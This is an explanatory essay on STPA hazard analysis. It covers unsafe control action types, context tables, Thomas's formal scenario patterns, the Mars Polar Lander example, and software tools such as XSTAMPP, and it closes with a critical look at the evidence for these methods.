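The Handbook's rules for writing a context keep it separate from causes and outcomes. "Autobrake brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" is incorrect because it describes a possible cause, and so is "Autobrake brakes, resulting in a collision", which gives an outcome instead of the conditions that make braking unsafe.

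Prose contexts are quicker to write, but they make omissions harder to see. The chapter's six sample UCAs for Autobrake include a failure to brake after landing but omit a failure to brake during an abandoned takeoff, although Autobrake is responsible for both. Leveson and Thomas label the list as partial, so this isn't an error. But a context table with a variable for the phase of flight would have a row for abandoned takeoffs, while nothing in the prose list prompts the analyst to consider them.

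Without the tables, software also cannot run Thomas's check for conflicts, which depends on whether giving the command is hazardous in each context and whether withholding it is. The Handbook is meant for people new to STPA, which may be why its tutorial leaves out the tables and the check.

### Whether the four types are complete

Leveson and Thomas call the four UCA types "provably complete" but don't give a proof. A simple argument supports their completeness. If a controller doesn't give a command, the UCA belongs to the first type. If it does, the problem may be when the command starts, how long it lasts, or something else, which the second type can include.

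The types overlap because a late brake command is also missing until it arrives. The two types in Thomas's thesis are complete for the same reason, but they don't overlap.

This kind of completeness is less useful than it sounds. By the same argument, the older list without "applied too long" was already complete, because analysts could have put such commands under "provided", but they still overlooked them. The extra category helped because it prompted analysts to think about duration, but no list of types can show them which contexts to consider.

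### How the thesis gets from tables to causes

Once analysts have the UCAs, they need to find out why each could occur. Thomas writes that before his thesis, analysts did this by brainstorming around a generic diagram of flaws in a control loop. He uses the context tables to give them more specific starting points.

If a command is hazardous in some context, the controller may give it because its process model has the wrong value for one of the variables. Software can therefore list the possible flaws by reversing each value in the context. For example, if the doors do not open when the train is stopped and there is an emergency, the controller's process model may wrongly show that the train is moving or that there is no emergency. One such flaw can lead to several UCAs, so analysts save time by looking for its causes only once.

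Thomas's table of these flaws contains an error. It lists the controller's incorrect belief that the train is moving as a cause of opening the doors on a moving train. That belief would be correct, and a reason to keep the doors shut. The entry should be a belief that the train is stopped.

The slip carries over into the next table, which lists how feedback could produce each flaw. The table covers the controller treating a stopped train as moving but omits the case where it treats a moving train as stopped, so the thesis leaves out the feedback problems that could open the doors while the train is moving. Thomas proposes having software reverse the values, which should avoid this mistake.

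Thomas also suggests using the tables to choose safe defaults. If the controller receives no signal about the train's position, it could assume that the train is not at a platform. He reasons that wrongly assuming this may not cause a hazard, whereas wrongly assuming the train is at a platform could open the doors in the wrong place. But his table lists the first error as a reason why the doors might stay closed on a person at a platform. Designers therefore need to check a default against every UCA before relying on it.

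The next step is to turn the flaws into basic scenarios. The controller may hold each false belief because a necessary signal did not arrive or because it received a wrong one. Late signals can cause late commands. Three more scenarios cover problems after the controller decides: the doors do not open when commanded, open without a command, or open too late. The train example has 17 basic scenarios in total.

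According to Thomas, software can generate the basic scenarios, but people have to supply most of the specific causes. For an emergency signal that never reaches the controller, he suggests three:

- The sensor no longer works after years without an emergency.
- Other substances in the air, such as gas from batteries, overwhelm a gas sensor.
- The sensor is the wrong type to detect this emergency.

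These causes lead to design requirements, such as testing the sensor regularly or installing a manual emergency lever. The context can also suggest causes. For example, a fire that makes it necessary to open the doors may also disable the mechanism that opens them.

This derivation covers only false beliefs and problems in carrying out commands. A controller with accurate information can still make the wrong decision. In one of the Handbook's examples, the flight crew receives a warning that the brake controller is faulty but doesn't switch the controller off, because the operating procedures don't include that step. Leveson and Thomas therefore ask analysts to also consider flawed decision rules, controller failures and unsafe commands from other controllers.

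They also warn against listing causes such as "wheel speed sensor failure" on their own, because this hides how several factors can combine. A full scenario explains the sequence. For instance, the measured wheel speed may briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is working, so Autobrake registers the aircraft as stopped and does not brake.

### Thomas's formal scenarios

The Handbook's guidance still left much of the search for scenarios to the analyst. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, repeats a complaint that the UCA process works well "but the scenario process feels ad-hoc". He proposes giving scenarios fixed sentence patterns, as the thesis did for UCAs.

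Every UCA leads to four classes of scenario. Thomas demonstrates them with the Mars Polar Lander, using the UCA that the engine controller gives the shutdown command while the lander is in the air:

| Class | General pattern | Mars Polar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe controller behaviour | The controller receives correct information but still gives the command | The touchdown input correctly indicates that the lander is in the air, but the controller shuts down the engines |
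| 2. Unsafe feedback | The controller's information does not show the true context | The lander is in the air, but the touchdown input does not indicate this |
| 3. Unsafe control path | The controller does not give the command, but the process receives it | The controller sends no shutdown command, but the lander receives one |
| 4. Unsafe process behaviour | The process does not receive the command but acts as if it had | The engines receive no shutdown command but stop anyway |

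For a UCA in which the controller fails to give a command, the last two patterns are reversed. In class 3, the controller sends the command but the process does not receive it. In class 4, the process receives the command but does not respond. Thomas also gives versions for timing and duration, which makes 16 patterns in all.

The four classes cover every case in a simple control loop. If the controller gave the command, its information about the context was either adequate (class 1) or inadequate (class 2). If the controller did not give the command, the process either received it anyway (class 3) or acted without it (class 4). This guarantees that analysts consider all four classes, but not that they find every cause, since each class can have any number of them.

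Thomas divides the work into four stages:

1. Write the high-level scenarios by filling in the patterns.
2. Look for solutions to them.
3. Refine the scenarios by finding specific causes.
4. Look for solutions to the refined scenarios.

Looking for solutions before finding every cause can save work. For class 1, Thomas suggests that the software should not shut down the engines unless a sensor currently indicates a landing. He says the real software lacked this requirement, which contributed to the crash. The false touchdown signal was brief, so a check at the moment of shutdown could have prevented the accident whatever caused the signal.

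To refine a scenario, the analyst can ask people who know the system. Thomas reports that experts in one project came up with causes in less than 15 minutes. For a more rigorous search in class 1, the analyst goes through a general model of a controller: its responsibilities, decision rules, process model, way of interpreting signals, current mode and other inputs. Thomas gives a hypothetical example in which the lander's controller ignores the touchdown sensors after detecting a fault. If the analyst traces the problem to a bad signal from outside the controller, the search continues under class 2.

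The lander's actual problem shows how class 2 works. Thomas first assumes that the touchdown sensor is working as specified, so if it reports a touchdown, it must have detected vibration above its threshold. The analyst can then ask the engineers what could cause that much vibration while the lander is still in the air. Possible causes include the legs unfolding and the parachute opening. The engineers could then ignore early signals, filter out brief ones or use a different kind of sensor.

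This is a better question than whether the sensor might fail, because it leads the analyst to a cause in which nothing fails. But Thomas already knew how the mission ended. The question also helps only if the analyst knows that the sensor responds to vibration and can find someone who knows what shakes the legs.

In *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) says the approach has been tested for eight years. He lists 14 applications, including nuclear power, spacecraft, military aircraft, cars, and software at Google. In every case, he reports, the method found loss scenarios that people had overlooked. The problems included catastrophic flaws in aircraft control systems that had passed certification but had not yet entered operation.

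Finding such flaws is valuable whether or not the method deserves the credit. But Thomas doesn't report how many scenarios were found or missed, and he has no comparison group. A second analysis of a complicated system will often find something new, even if it uses the same method as the first. To isolate the effect of the patterns, similar teams would have to analyse the same system for the same length of time, some with the patterns and some without.

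Thomas acknowledges that the method has more rules and takes longer to teach, and he doesn't know whether it takes longer to use. He also says that its formal structure could make it possible to automate parts of the work and to write mathematical proofs about coverage. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies UCAs and Thomas's scenario method to the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

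### What the software tools automate

The tools work mostly on the earlier part of the analysis, where they can compute results from context tables. In a 2016 master's thesis, Suo presents a prototype that simplifies the results of a UCA analysis and turns them into formal, executable requirements. Suo's case study concerns new features that manufacturers add to cars. Each may be safe on its own but require something that conflicts with another feature.

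The tool generates requirements for each feature and checks whether engineers have resolved the conflicts between them. It also identifies the decisions that several design teams need to make together. This extends Thomas's conflict check from one command to a system that several teams design. People still have to judge which commands are hazardous and decide how to resolve the conflicts.

Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner built an open-source platform called XSTAMPP at the University of Stuttgart. Their paper *XSTAMPP 2.0* describes an add-on that generates context tables automatically, then translates the refined safety requirements into linear temporal logic, a notation for stating what must always be true or must eventually happen. One such requirement could be that the controller never opens the doors while the train is moving.

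Once the requirements are in this form, a program called a model checker can check every state of a software model for violations. If it finds one, it produces a sequence of steps that leads to the violation, which engineers can use to find the error.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016), in *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach*, extend this to testing. The process has both manual and automatic parts:

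| Task | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Draw the control structure and choose the process model variables | Analyst |
| Generate the combinations of values | Software |
| Judge which combinations are hazardous | Analyst |
| Write the requirements in temporal logic | Software |
| Build a state diagram of the controller's safe behaviour | Analyst and software designer |
| Convert the diagram into a test model and check it against the requirements | Software |
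| Generate test cases and link each to a requirement | Software |

Their earlier version relied on a general testing tool. Engineers had to write the model as a Java program and could not check it against the results of the safety analysis. The new version makes that check possible. But if the analyst judged a hazardous combination to be safe, the software will carry the mistake into the tests.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner demonstrate the process on a Lego robot with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a vehicle's speed to the traffic ahead. The robot is convenient for testing the whole process, but it is far simpler than a car.

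Large tables remain a problem even with software, because someone has to judge the rows. For large systems, *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA* proposes a shortcut from software testing. The analyst includes enough rows to cover every combination of values for any two variables, or any three, and so on, rather than every combination for all the variables.

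The shortcut can make tables much shorter. Four variables with two values each have 16 combinations, but five rows are enough to include every pair of values. However, the shortcut gives up the main advantage of Thomas's tables. In his door example, keeping the doors closed is hazardous when the train is stopped at a platform and a person is in the doorway. This hazard depends on three values together, so a table that covers only pairs could leave it out. Thomas's own shortcut avoids this problem. Engineers write rules, and software applies them to every row.

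### Tests of STPA and of context tables

Leveson and Thomas report that many evaluations have compared STPA with older methods such as fault tree analysis. In all of them, they say, STPA found every cause that the older methods found and many more, often involving software or situations in which nothing had failed. It also took much less time and money. In some cases, the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found the cause.

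The last kind of test is the most persuasive, because analysts who don't know about an accident can't work backwards from it. But the Handbook doesn't give the number of analysts or systems, and refers readers to workshop presentations for details. Comparing STPA with fault trees also cannot show whether context tables help, since analysts can use STPA without the tables.

The evidence for Thomas's systematic procedure comes from individual projects. Thomas lists early applications to a radiation therapy machine at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, automated driving features, a procedure for aircraft crossing oceans and a Japanese cargo spacecraft. In the thesis, he says that work on spacecraft and air transport identified safety requirements that nobody had considered during normal development. He is comparing the results with ordinary engineering work, so the improvement could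 have come from the tables, from STPA in general or from doing another safety review.
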